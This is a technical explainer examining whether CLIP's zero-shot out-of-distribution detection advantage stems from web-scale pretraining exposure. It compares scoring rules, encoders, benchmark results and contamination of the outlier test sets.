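# Does web-scale pretraining exposure explain CLIP's advantage at zero-shot out-of-distribution detection?

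## Outlier detection, CLIP and the disputed advantage

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a test image belongs to none of the classes on a classifier's list. For example, a phone app that identifies dogs from a list of 120 breeds will return one of those breeds for every photograph, even one of a wolf or a parked car. An OOD detector measures how well the photograph fits the listed breeds and withholds the answer when the fit is poor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, give two examples where more is at stake: a self-driving car that meets an unidentified obstacle, and a diagnostic system that must not confuse a lesion with normal tissue.

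The classes on the list are the in-distribution (ID) classes, and a test image from any other class is an outlier. The terms come from an older definition, under which an outlier was an image from a different distribution than the training images. That definition fits poorly with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, explain that for CLIP an outlier is an image that matches none of the class names the user supplies, whatever the pretraining data contained. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) had used the same definition in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. A wolf is therefore an outlier for the dog app even if the pretraining data included thousands of captioned wolves. Since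 CLIP may have seen such outliers in pretraining, that exposure might partly explain its success at rejecting them.

Outliers also differ in difficulty. A wolf is a near outlier for the dog app, because it closely resembles the ID classes, and a parked car is a far outlier. Near and far are harder to separate with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard image-recognition dataset. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, classifies test sets as near if detectors do badly on them and as far otherwise. iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, is far by that rule, but Li and colleagues, who group test sets by similarity of meaning, list it as near. A claim that a detector "wins on near outliers" therefore depends on which grouping is used.

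### Two measures of success

A detector scores each image, giving higher scores to images that seem to belong to an ID class, and accepts as ID those that score above a threshold. The two usual performance measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

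Suppose the dog app is given 20 photographs of dogs and four outliers. Ten dogs score 0.80, nine score 0.60 and one blurry dog scores 0.30. The outliers score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. The dog scores higher in 69 of the 80 possible pairs of a dog and an outlier, so the AUROC is about 86%. A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 dogs, or 95%. One of the four outliers scores above that threshold, so the FPR95 is 25%.

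If one of the dogs scoring 0.60 drops to 0.35, AUROC changes only slightly, to 85%. But the threshold has to fall to 0.35 to keep 19 dogs, which lets a second outlier through and doubles FPR95 to 50%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, so two detectors with nearly equal AUROC can have very different FPR95.

FPR95 depends on which group counts as "positive". Ming and colleagues treat ID images as the positives, which gives the definition used above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positives, so FPR95 becomes the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the original 24 scores, this raises FPR95 from 25% to 50%. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed with a one-line proof in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

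Their paper also illustrates why detection compares scores between inputs instead of taking a classifier's confidence at face value. When they fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, it gave the digit it rated most likely an average probability of 91%. Yet the AUROC for telling noise from real digits was 90%, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

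*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction, measures how well the picture and text match.

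Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Within a batch every image can be combined with every text, which gives about 1.07 billion combinations, and only 32,768 of them are real pairs. Each training step adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of real pairs move together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$ divided by a temperature $\tau$, a number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the quantity that training reduces is

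$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is small when the model matches image $i$ to its own text among all the texts in the batch, and the second is small when it matches text $i$ to its own image. Radford and colleagues suggest viewing each training step as a new classification task with 32,768 classes, where each class has one example and a description instead of a label.

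Classification afterwards needs no further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector $t_k$. For an image with vector $v$, the probability of class $k$ among $K$ classes is

$$p(k \mid v) = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}.$$

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet-1K this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on those images and their labels.

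These probabilities always sum to one over the names on the list. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* that CLIP by itself will therefore match any image to one of the given names, just as the dog app does. CLIP needs an added scoring rule to work as a detector. Researchers call the resulting detector zero-shot when it uses the names of the ID classes and no ID images, although some dispute whether "zero-shot" is a fair term for a model with CLIP's pretraining.

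### Encoders that learn without text

CLIP is usually compared with a network like ResNet-50 that is trained on the labels of ImageNet-1K. This network has 1,000 outputs, one per class, and training raises the output for the correct class and lowers the rest. The labels are index numbers, which don't indicate that two breeds of terrier are more alike than a terrier and a truck, so the network has to learn any such relation from the images. Adding a class requires collecting labelled images and training again, whereas CLIP needs only the new class's name.

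Self-supervised models train without labels or captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) developed one such model, DINOv2, at Meta. It trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network when the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. A second task hides patches of the image from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's output at those patches. The resulting encoder produces vectors that are not linked to words, so it cannot use a list of class names without labelled ID images. Researchers usually use these images to train a linear probe, a single linear classifier on the frozen encoder's outputs. In comparisons, DINOv2 therefore relies on labelled images that zero-shot CLIP does not need.

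The pretraining sets behind these models differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand.

| Pretraining set | Size | What comes with each image | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million images | one of 1,000 labels | ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million images | one of about 21,800 labels | some vision transformers |
| LVD-142M | 142 million images | nothing | DINOv2 |
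| OpenAI's set | 400 million pairs | text from the web | OpenAI's CLIP |
| LVD-1689M | about 1.7 billion images | nothing | DINOv3 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion pairs | English text from the web | open CLIP models |

How each pretraining set was collected matters as much as its size. Radford and colleagues searched the web for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet also takes its classes. Many outlier test sets draw on ImageNet-21K, so the names of their classes were very probably among the queries. OpenAI has not published the pretraining set, so nobody outside the company can check which images the searches returned.

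LAION-2B is open to inspection. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, collected images from a public archive of web pages, along with their alt-text, the description that a page's author attaches to a picture. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and discarded every English pair that scored below 0.28. Models trained on LAION-2B are therefore not fully independent of OpenAI's model, because it was used to filter their training data.

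Some models trained without captions now also use web-scale data. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and retrieved those that looked most like the images in ImageNet and several other curated collections. They removed near-duplicates of their benchmarks' test images, but such a filter leaves in other pictures of the same species or objects. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a text-free model whose training set approaches LAION-2B in size. A text-free encoder may therefore also have been trained on images of the outlier classes, though without the class names.

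### Why a plain comparison cannot name the cause

Ming and colleagues reported in 2022 that CLIP, with no training on in-distribution images, matched or beat strong detectors that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Later results are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP, a DINOv2 linear probe and an ImageNet-1K classifier, all with the same medium-sized architecture. CLIP clearly beat the ImageNet classifier on far outliers, but the result on near outliers was inconclusive. The DINOv2 probe beat the ImageNet classifier in every test, so an encoder can improve considerably on ImageNet training without any text.

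On the newest benchmark, ImageNet-trained classifiers detect outliers better than CLIP-type models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet-1K's validation set that were given one of the 1,000 class labels but show something outside all of those classes. These are very near outliers, since people had mistaken each of them for an ID class. The best detector on an ImageNet-trained classifier, a DINOv3 linear probe, had an FPR95 of 64.4%, and ResNet-50 had 80.2%. Among eight zero-shot models of CLIP's type, using scores based on the ID class names, the lowest FPR95 was 87.0%. The comparison favoured the classifiers, which had learned from ImageNet's training images and could each use the best of 21 scoring rules, against seven for the zero-shot models. Still, the result contradicts the general claim that CLIP is the better outlier detector.

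Comparisons that favour CLIP usually change several things at once. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 25 encoders and found that the features of the largest CLIP model outperformed those of ImageNet-supervised networks on ImageNet-based tests. That model's image encoder has 1.84 billion parameters, compared with 24 million for a ResNet-50, and its training set was more than 1,500 times the size of ImageNet-1K. It was also trained on images and sentences from the open web rather than on numbered labels for a fixed set of objects. Zhang and colleagues held the architecture constant, which removes the difference in model size but not the others.

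CLIP's advantage has several possible explanations. Language may be responsible, either because captions teach the image encoder distinctions that labels do not, or because class names make good reference points at test time. The encoder may be larger, or its training data more plentiful or more varied. The tests may favor CLIP, for instance if most outliers are far from the ID classes or if some images labeled as outliers actually show ID classes. Or the cause may be pretraining exposure, meaning the model's earlier contact with the outlier images themselves, with other images of the same concepts, or with their names. Exposure is the hardest explanation to isolate because it tends to grow as the data becomes larger and more varied. It could also either help or hurt detection. An encoder that has learned what wolves look like may place them well away from dogs, or it may confidently match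 a wolf to the most similar breed among the ID classes.

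## How each detector turns an image into a score

An encoder turns an image into a vector, and a detector uses a formula to reduce that vector to a single score. The same encoder can separate outliers well with one formula and badly with another, so comparing CLIP with a vision-only encoder also means comparing the formulas researchers used with them. Five formulas, with their variants, appear in most of these comparisons: maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance, k-nearest-neighbour distance and maximum concept matching (MCM).

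### Scores from a classifier's outputs

A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers called logits, one per class. Write $f_k$ for the logit of class $k$. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, converts the logits to probabilities and takes the largest:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j}}.$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability, because a classifier is expected to spread its probability over several classes when none of them fits. MSP needs only the logits, but to get them, one must train a classifier on labelled in-distribution (ID) images, either as a whole network or as a linear probe on a frozen encoder.

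MSP typically fails through overconfidence, partly because its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An image with logits 12, 4 and 4 and an image with logits 8, 0 and 0 both get an MSP of 0.9993, although the first has a higher logit for every class.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

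$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{j} e^{f_j}.$$

This is the negative of a quantity that physicists call free energy, hence the name. It is close to the largest logit when one logit dominates, so the two images above score about 12 and 8. Liu and colleagues also derived how the two scores relate:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k f_k - S_{\text{energy}}.$$

Both terms on the right tend to be high for ID images, so subtracting one cancels some of the useful signal. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) gave an ID image and a photograph of a house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Switching from MSP to energy lowered that network's average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%.

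Energy does not outperform MSP on every network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five outlier sets and found an average FPR95 of 52.7% for MSP and 53.0% for energy. With ResNet-50, energy did far worse than MSP, at 95.9% against 72.0%. The level of the logits helps only if it is higher for ID images than for outliers, which ordinary classifier training does not guarantee.

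### Scores from distances between images

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use the feature vector $v$, usually taken from the layer just before the logits, instead of the logits themselves. Both rely on the assumption that outliers lie far from the ID images in this feature space, but they measure distance differently.

The Mahalanobis score starts by averaging the feature vectors of the labelled ID images in each class $c$, which gives a class centre $\mu_c$. It then pools the scatter of all $N$ images around their own class centres into one covariance matrix $C$. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest centre, measured relative to that scatter:

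$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(v_i-\mu_c)(v_i-\mu_c)^{\top},$$

$$d_c(v) = (v-\mu_c)^{\top}C^{-1}(v-\mu_c), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(v) = -\min_c d_c(v).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of image $i$. The inverse matrix $C^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID images vary little. Suppose images of a class typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, uncorrelated direction. A test image 10 units from the centre has a distance of 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 100 if it deviates in the second.

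The original 2018 version added up distances from several layers of the network, using weights tuned on example outliers, according to *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021). Most later work uses a single layer and no example outliers.

Plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near outliers. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance as a remedy. It adds a distance $d_0$, computed in the same way from the centre and scatter of all ID images with the labels ignored, and subtracts it:

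$$S_{\text{rel}}(v) = -\min_c\,\bigl(d_c(v) - d_0(v)\bigr).$$

A photograph of a dog in odd lighting may lie far from every class centre and about equally far from the overall centre. Subtracting the distance to the overall centre from the distance to a class centre removes much of what the two share and leaves the part that bears on class membership. Adaloglou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 73.1% for the plain distance and 96.3% for the relative one, using the largest CLIP encoder with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers.

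Müller and Hein found another weakness in the Mahalanobis formula, which models each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and gives all the clouds the same shape and size. In a space of about 1,000 dimensions, vectors drawn from such a cloud would all have nearly the same length. In many networks, the real lengths vary widely within and between classes, and short vectors get small distances even when the image is an outlier. Plain black or single-colour images, which activate a network only weakly, can therefore be mistaken for ID. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images of this kind and counted a test as failed if the FPR95 was 10% or more. One CLIP-pretrained classifier failed 14.

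Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

$$\hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The class centres, the covariance matrix and the test image all use $\hat v$ in place of $v$. With this change, the CLIP-pretrained classifier passed all 17 tests. Across the 44 classifiers, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three classifiers improved. Applying the same step to the relative distance lowered its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%.

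Ming and colleagues left CLIP's features unnormalized in their Mahalanobis baseline because a Gaussian does not naturally fit points on a sphere. This reasoning is sound in theory, but in the classifiers where plain Mahalanobis distance had done badly, Müller and Hein found that normalized features fit the Gaussian model better than unnormalized ones.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the normalized vectors of the ID training images in a bank. They then find the $k$-th closest one to the test image, written $\hat v_{(k)}$, and use the distance to it:

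$$S_{k\text{NN}}(v) = -\lVert \hat v - \hat v_{(k)}\rVert.$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so ranking by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking by highest cosine similarity. Adaloglou and colleagues use cosine similarity to compute the version with $k=1$. The score needs the bank but no labels. For ImageNet-1K and vectors of 768 numbers, the bank takes about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

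The nearest-neighbour score fails when the wrong features drive similarity. It weights all embedding directions equally, so an outlier photographed against a familiar background may land close to an ID image. With $k=1$, a single mislabelled image in the bank admits every outlier that resembles it, but a larger $k$ gives some protection. The score also depends on whether the encoder's training made cosine similarity meaningful, which contrastive training such as CLIP's does directly but classifier training does not necessarily do.

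### Maximum concept matching

MCM uses the names of the ID classes in place of ID images. Let $s_k$ be the cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector of class name $k$. Ming and colleagues define the score as the largest of the class probabilities that CLIP uses for classification,

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

with the temperature $\tau$ set to 1 by default. This is MSP with $s_k/\tau$ in place of the logits, and the text vectors serve as the class centres.

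The softmax divides by a sum over all class names, so the score reflects how far an image's best match exceeds its average match. This gap is usually larger for ID images than for outliers. The largest cosine similarity alone does not capture it. CLIP's similarities mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3, and an ID image's best match is often no higher than an outlier's. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, dropping the softmax raised the average FPR95 from 42.7% to 69.1%. On narrower tasks, such as telling car models or pet breeds from unrelated scenes, dropping it made almost no difference.

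Ming and colleagues also proved a condition under which the softmax cannot hurt. They assume that an outlier's similarities are fairly uniform, so that its second-best match $s_{(2)}$ exceeds the average of all matches but the best by less than some small $\delta$. Let $\lambda$ be the acceptance threshold with the softmax and $\lambda'$ the threshold without it. MCM then accepts no more outliers than the plain maximum does if

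$$\tau > \frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda' + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}.$$

For a task with 100 ImageNet classes, they estimated $\lambda = 0.011$, $\lambda' = 0.26$, $\delta = 0.03$ and $s_{(2)} = 0.23$. These values make the right-hand side about 0.65, so a temperature of 1 satisfies the condition. The threshold $\lambda$ changes with temperature, so the bound must be recomputed for each $\tau$.

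MCM represents the ID classes only by their names, which explains its failures. An outlier that closely resembles a listed class can match that class's name strongly, as a wolf might match "husky". An ID image may also match its own class name weakly if the name is ambiguous or rare in captions. Prompt wording also has some effect. With a larger CLIP model, averaging the text vectors of five templates lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from 38.2% to 35.2%.

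Results from even this simple formula have been hard to reproduce. For the same CLIP architecture and the iNaturalist outliers, Ming and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 30.9%, but Adaloglou and colleagues got 52.2% when they repeated the test. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute the gap to different model weights, yet Ming and colleagues report similar results with OpenAI's own weights. Differences in wording or temperature could also explain the gap.

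### What the temperature changes

Take a task with three ID classes. An ID image has cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to the three names, and an outlier has 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20. At temperature 1, the ID image's MCM score is

$$\frac{e^{0.30}}{e^{0.30}+e^{0.20}+e^{0.20}} = \frac{1.350}{3.793} \approx 0.356.$$

At temperature 0.01 the exponents become 30, 20 and 20, and the score rises to 0.9999. The energy score can use the same similarities, with $s_k/\tau$ as the logits.

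| Score | ID image | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, temperature 1 | 0.356 | 0.341 |
| MCM, temperature 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.936 |
| Energy, temperature 1 | 1.333 | 1.315 |
| Energy, temperature 0.01 | 30.00 | 24.07 |

All four scores put the ID image first. The small gap at temperature 1 is no disadvantage, since AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. But with many classes the temperature can change the order as well. Dividing the top and bottom of the MCM formula by its largest term gives

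$$\frac{1}{S_{\text{MCM}}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-(s_{\max}-s_k)/\tau},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the best similarity. When the temperature is high compared with the differences between similarities, every class contributes almost equally to this sum. The score is then approximately

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar s}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity. High temperatures therefore rank images by how far the best match stands above the average. This explains why Ming and colleagues got similar results at every temperature from 0.5 to 100, since in that range $\tau$ rescales the scores and barely affects their order.

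At temperature 0.01, a class that trails the best match by 0.01 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one that trails by 0.10 adds only 0.00005. The sum now depends mainly on classes close to the best match, although hundreds of moderately distant classes can still contribute noticeably together.

A hypothetical example with 1,000 ID classes illustrates the effect. A photograph of a terrier, which is one of the classes, has a similarity of 0.30 to the name of its own breed, 0.295 to that of a closely related breed, and 0.15 to each of the other 998 names. A photograph of a wolf, which is not one of the classes, has a similarity of 0.28 to "husky" and 0.20 to each of the other 999 names.

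| Score | Terrier (ID) | Wolf (outlier) | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, temperature 1 | 0.00116 | 0.00108 | yes |
| MCM, temperature 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.75 | no |
| Energy, temperature 1 | 7.06 | 7.11 | no |
| Energy, temperature 0.01 | 30.47 | 28.29 | yes |

At the low temperature, MCM gives the terrier a lower score because two of the listed breeds fit it almost equally well. Energy ranks the two images incorrectly at the high temperature, where it mostly reflects the average similarity to all names, which is higher for the wolf. At the low temperature, energy mostly reflects the best match, which is higher for the terrier.

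The example does not show which temperature is better in practice, because with other numbers a different temperature could do better. One experiment suggests that comparing the best match with close rivals works poorly on ImageNet-1K, which contains many similar classes. When Ming and colleagues scored images only by the gap between the best and second-best match, the average FPR95 was 89.2%. Rozumnyi and colleagues nevertheless use a temperature of 0.01 for all their CLIP-type models. "MCM" scores from two papers may therefore rank the same images differently.

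### What each score needs to know about the ID classes

The formulas also differ in how much information about the task they use.

| Score | ID class names | ID labels | ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or energy on a classifier | no | yes | to train the classifier |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | no | yes | to compute centres and scatter |
| Mahalanobis with automatic clusters | no | no | to find the clusters |
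| k-nearest neighbours | no | no | as a bank at test time |
| MCM, or energy on CLIP similarities | yes | no | none |
| Pseudo-label probing | yes | no | to train a linear layer |

The automatic-cluster version of Mahalanobis distance groups the ID images by similarity and uses the group centres in place of class centres. In pseudo-label probing, a method from Adaloglou and colleagues, CLIP assigns each unlabelled ID image to the class name it matches best. A linear layer trained on these assignments then produces the logits for an energy or relative Mahalanobis score.

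The last column of the table leaves out the ID images needed to set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. MCM needs these images too. A user who has only the class names can rank images by how well they fit the classes, but can't tell where to set the threshold.

In a typical test of CLIP against vision-only detectors, the two sides differ in their rows of this table as well as in their encoders. When Ming and colleagues compared MCM with networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, CLIP had 1,000 class names, while the other networks had learned from 1.28 million labelled images. The vision-only networks had much more information about the task, which makes CLIP's good results more impressive. But they had no access to what the names mean, so a win for CLIP could come from the names or from the encoder.

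Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison has a similar imbalance, and the gap between its zero-shot models and ImageNet classifiers is smaller than stated earlier. The zero-shot models' FPR95 ranged from 71.8% to 87.0%, which overlaps with the ImageNet classifiers' range. The classifiers' wider choice of scores may account for some of the remaining difference.

CLIP itself imposes none of these limits. Its image encoder produces feature vectors like any other, so every score in the table that doesn't need class names can be computed from them without text. One can store CLIP vectors of ID images in a bank, compute class centres from them or train a linear probe on them. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) recommend running nearest neighbours directly on a pretrained encoder, because a linear probe learns its boundaries from ID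 images alone and some outliers fall on the wrong side of them.

### Changing one thing at a time

A fair comparison changes either the encoder or the score and holds the other constant. Any difference in results must then come from whichever one changed, whether that is the encoder, including its size and training, or the score, including the information it uses. Adaloglou and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, running the one-nearest-neighbour score on 25 encoders and a range of scores on the largest CLIP encoder.

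The choice of score can change which method detects better, even when the encoder stays the same. On ImageNet-1K, Ming and colleagues trained a linear probe on a medium-sized CLIP encoder and got an FPR95 of 59.9% with MSP and 35.9% with energy. MCM got 42.7% on the same encoder, which is better than the probe with MSP but worse than the probe with energy.

Using the same score for every encoder is not a complete solution either, because some scores suit some encoders better. Müller and Hein's results include two vision transformers of the same design and size. One was pretrained with CLIP on LAION-2B, and the other was pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels. Both were then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, so neither is a zero-shot detector. Their average FPR95 over five outlier sets was as follows.

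| Score | CLIP pretraining | Label pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Energy | 37.7% | 33.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 35.6% | 54.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.2% | 25.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.0% | 30.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 28.1% | 28.3% |

CLIP pretraining is better by almost 19 points with nearest neighbours, worse by more than 17 with plain Mahalanobis distance, and tied with Mahalanobis++. Each row is fair in that it uses the same score for both encoders, but a paper that reported only one row could conclude that CLIP pretraining is better, worse or no different, depending on the row. A claim that one encoder is better at detecting outliers is more convincing if it holds across several scores, or at least when each encoder is paired with the score that works best for it.

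A well-known argument for the value of language comes from Ming and colleagues, who compared MCM with Mahalanobis distance on the same CLIP encoder and found that MCM did far better. Keeping the encoder fixed was sound, but the Mahalanobis baseline used unnormalized features. For the CLIP-pretrained model in the table, normalization alone lowered FPR95 by 15 points. Some of MCM's lead may therefore come from a weak image-based baseline rather than from the use of text.

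## How large CLIP's advantage is, and on which test images

The usual evidence that CLIP detects outliers better than vision-only models is a table that Ming and colleagues published in 2022. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, they tested on four collections of outliers: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and from Places, and patterned surfaces from Textures. They compared MCM with seven trained detectors. Four were linear probes on CLIP's own frozen encoder, and three used other networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. One of those three was MOS, which sorts the ID classes into groups of similar concepts and runs on a convolutional network called BiT. The other two were vision transformers of the same sizes as CLIP's image encoders. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

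| Detector | Image encoder | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS | BiT | 9.3 | 40.6 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 40.0 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | ViT, base | 15.1 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 53.3 | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | ViT, large | 15.7 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 51.4 | 43.7 |
| Linear probe, MSP | CLIP, base | 40.9 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 59.9 |
| Linear probe, MSP | CLIP, large | 34.5 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 53.7 |
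| Linear probe, energy | CLIP, base | 21.6 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 51.2 | 35.9 |
| Linear probe, energy | CLIP, large | 10.6 | 30.5 | 32.3 | 44.4 | 29.4 |
| MCM, zero-shot | CLIP, base | 30.9 | 37.6 | 44.7 | 57.8 | 42.7 |
| MCM, zero-shot | CLIP, large | 28.4 | 29.0 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 38.2 |

MCM on the large CLIP model had a lower average FPR95 than all three non-CLIP networks, even though it needs only a list of class names. But its lead over MOS was 1.8 points, and that lead came from the two scene collections. On iNaturalist and Textures alone, it averaged 44.1%, against 34.9% for MOS and 33.6% for the large fine-tuned transformer.

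The base CLIP model does less well, with an average of 42.7% that is slightly better than the two fine-tuned transformers but worse than MOS. On iNaturalist, all three non-CLIP networks do much better than MCM on either CLIP model. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023), which introduced another CLIP-based detector, reports new runs of the other methods but takes MCM's results from the 2022 table.

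### Baselines that run on CLIP itself

MCM's largest margins are over linear probes. On the large model, its average FPR95 is 15.5 points lower than the MSP probe's. But the probes share all of CLIP's pretraining, including any exposure to the outliers, so these margins cannot show how much that pretraining helps.

The paper's headline figure, a 13.1-point gain in AUROC on a hard task, is another comparison of this kind. Ming and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar ones as outliers, with pairs such as dog and wolf. MCM reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 85.6% for Mahalanobis distance computed on CLIP's own image features. MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP reached 98.3%, so MCM's gain shrinks to 0.4 points when it is compared with a better score on the same pretrained model.

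The best detector in the 2022 table is the energy probe on the large CLIP model. Its average FPR95 is 14 points lower than that of the large fine-tuned transformer, and it does better on all four outlier sets. The table is therefore better evidence for CLIP's image encoder used with ID labels than for zero-shot detection. The encoder may not explain the whole gap, because the probe left CLIP's weights frozen while fine-tuning changed all of the transformer's weights. Adaloglou and colleagues compared the two procedures on one very large CLIP model and found that the linear probe beat full fine-tuning by an average of 7.3 AUROC points on ImageNet-based tests.

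### Outlier sets that contain ID objects

Places, where MCM did well, is a poor test of outlier detection. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, drew 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from the 1,000 ID classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 57.0% of Species (a collection of animals, plants and fungi), 41.6% of SSB-hard, 25.6% of Textures and 20.2% of ImageNet-O. Only iNaturalist (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%) had few such images. Adaloglou and colleagues cite some of these figures as "class overlap", although they are shares of images, and give 20.5% instead of 20.2% for ImageNet-O.

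Some of the contamination comes from overlap between the class lists. Places has a class "hayfield", for instance, and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In other cases the class is an outlier but the photograph also shows an ID object. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and many "striped" images in Textures show a zebra. Comparing class names can't catch these cases, so someone has to look at every image.

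ID objects in Places images can distort the score of even a detector that judges every image correctly. If it gave the images with an ID object the same scores as ordinary ID images, it would accept 95% of them at the usual threshold. That is about 57% of the whole set, and the benchmark would count each of these acceptances as an error. MCM on the large CLIP model has a reported FPR95 of 35.4%, far below 57%, so it must have rejected roughly two fifths of the images that do show an ID object.

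Contamination therefore penalizes detectors for recognizing ID objects, especially small ones or those in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photo of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognized the oranges, which are an ID class, and the benchmark counted its confident answer as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

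Removing the contaminated images improves the measured results of better detectors more. On Places, cleaning lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with Mahalanobis distance. On Species, the reductions were 25.6 and 33.2 points. Zero-shot CLIP classifies ImageNet images less accurately than networks trained on ImageNet labels, so contamination probably hurts its results less than theirs. The Places results would then overstate how well CLIP performs relative to those networks, although neither Bitterwolf and colleagues nor Ming and colleagues tested this directly.

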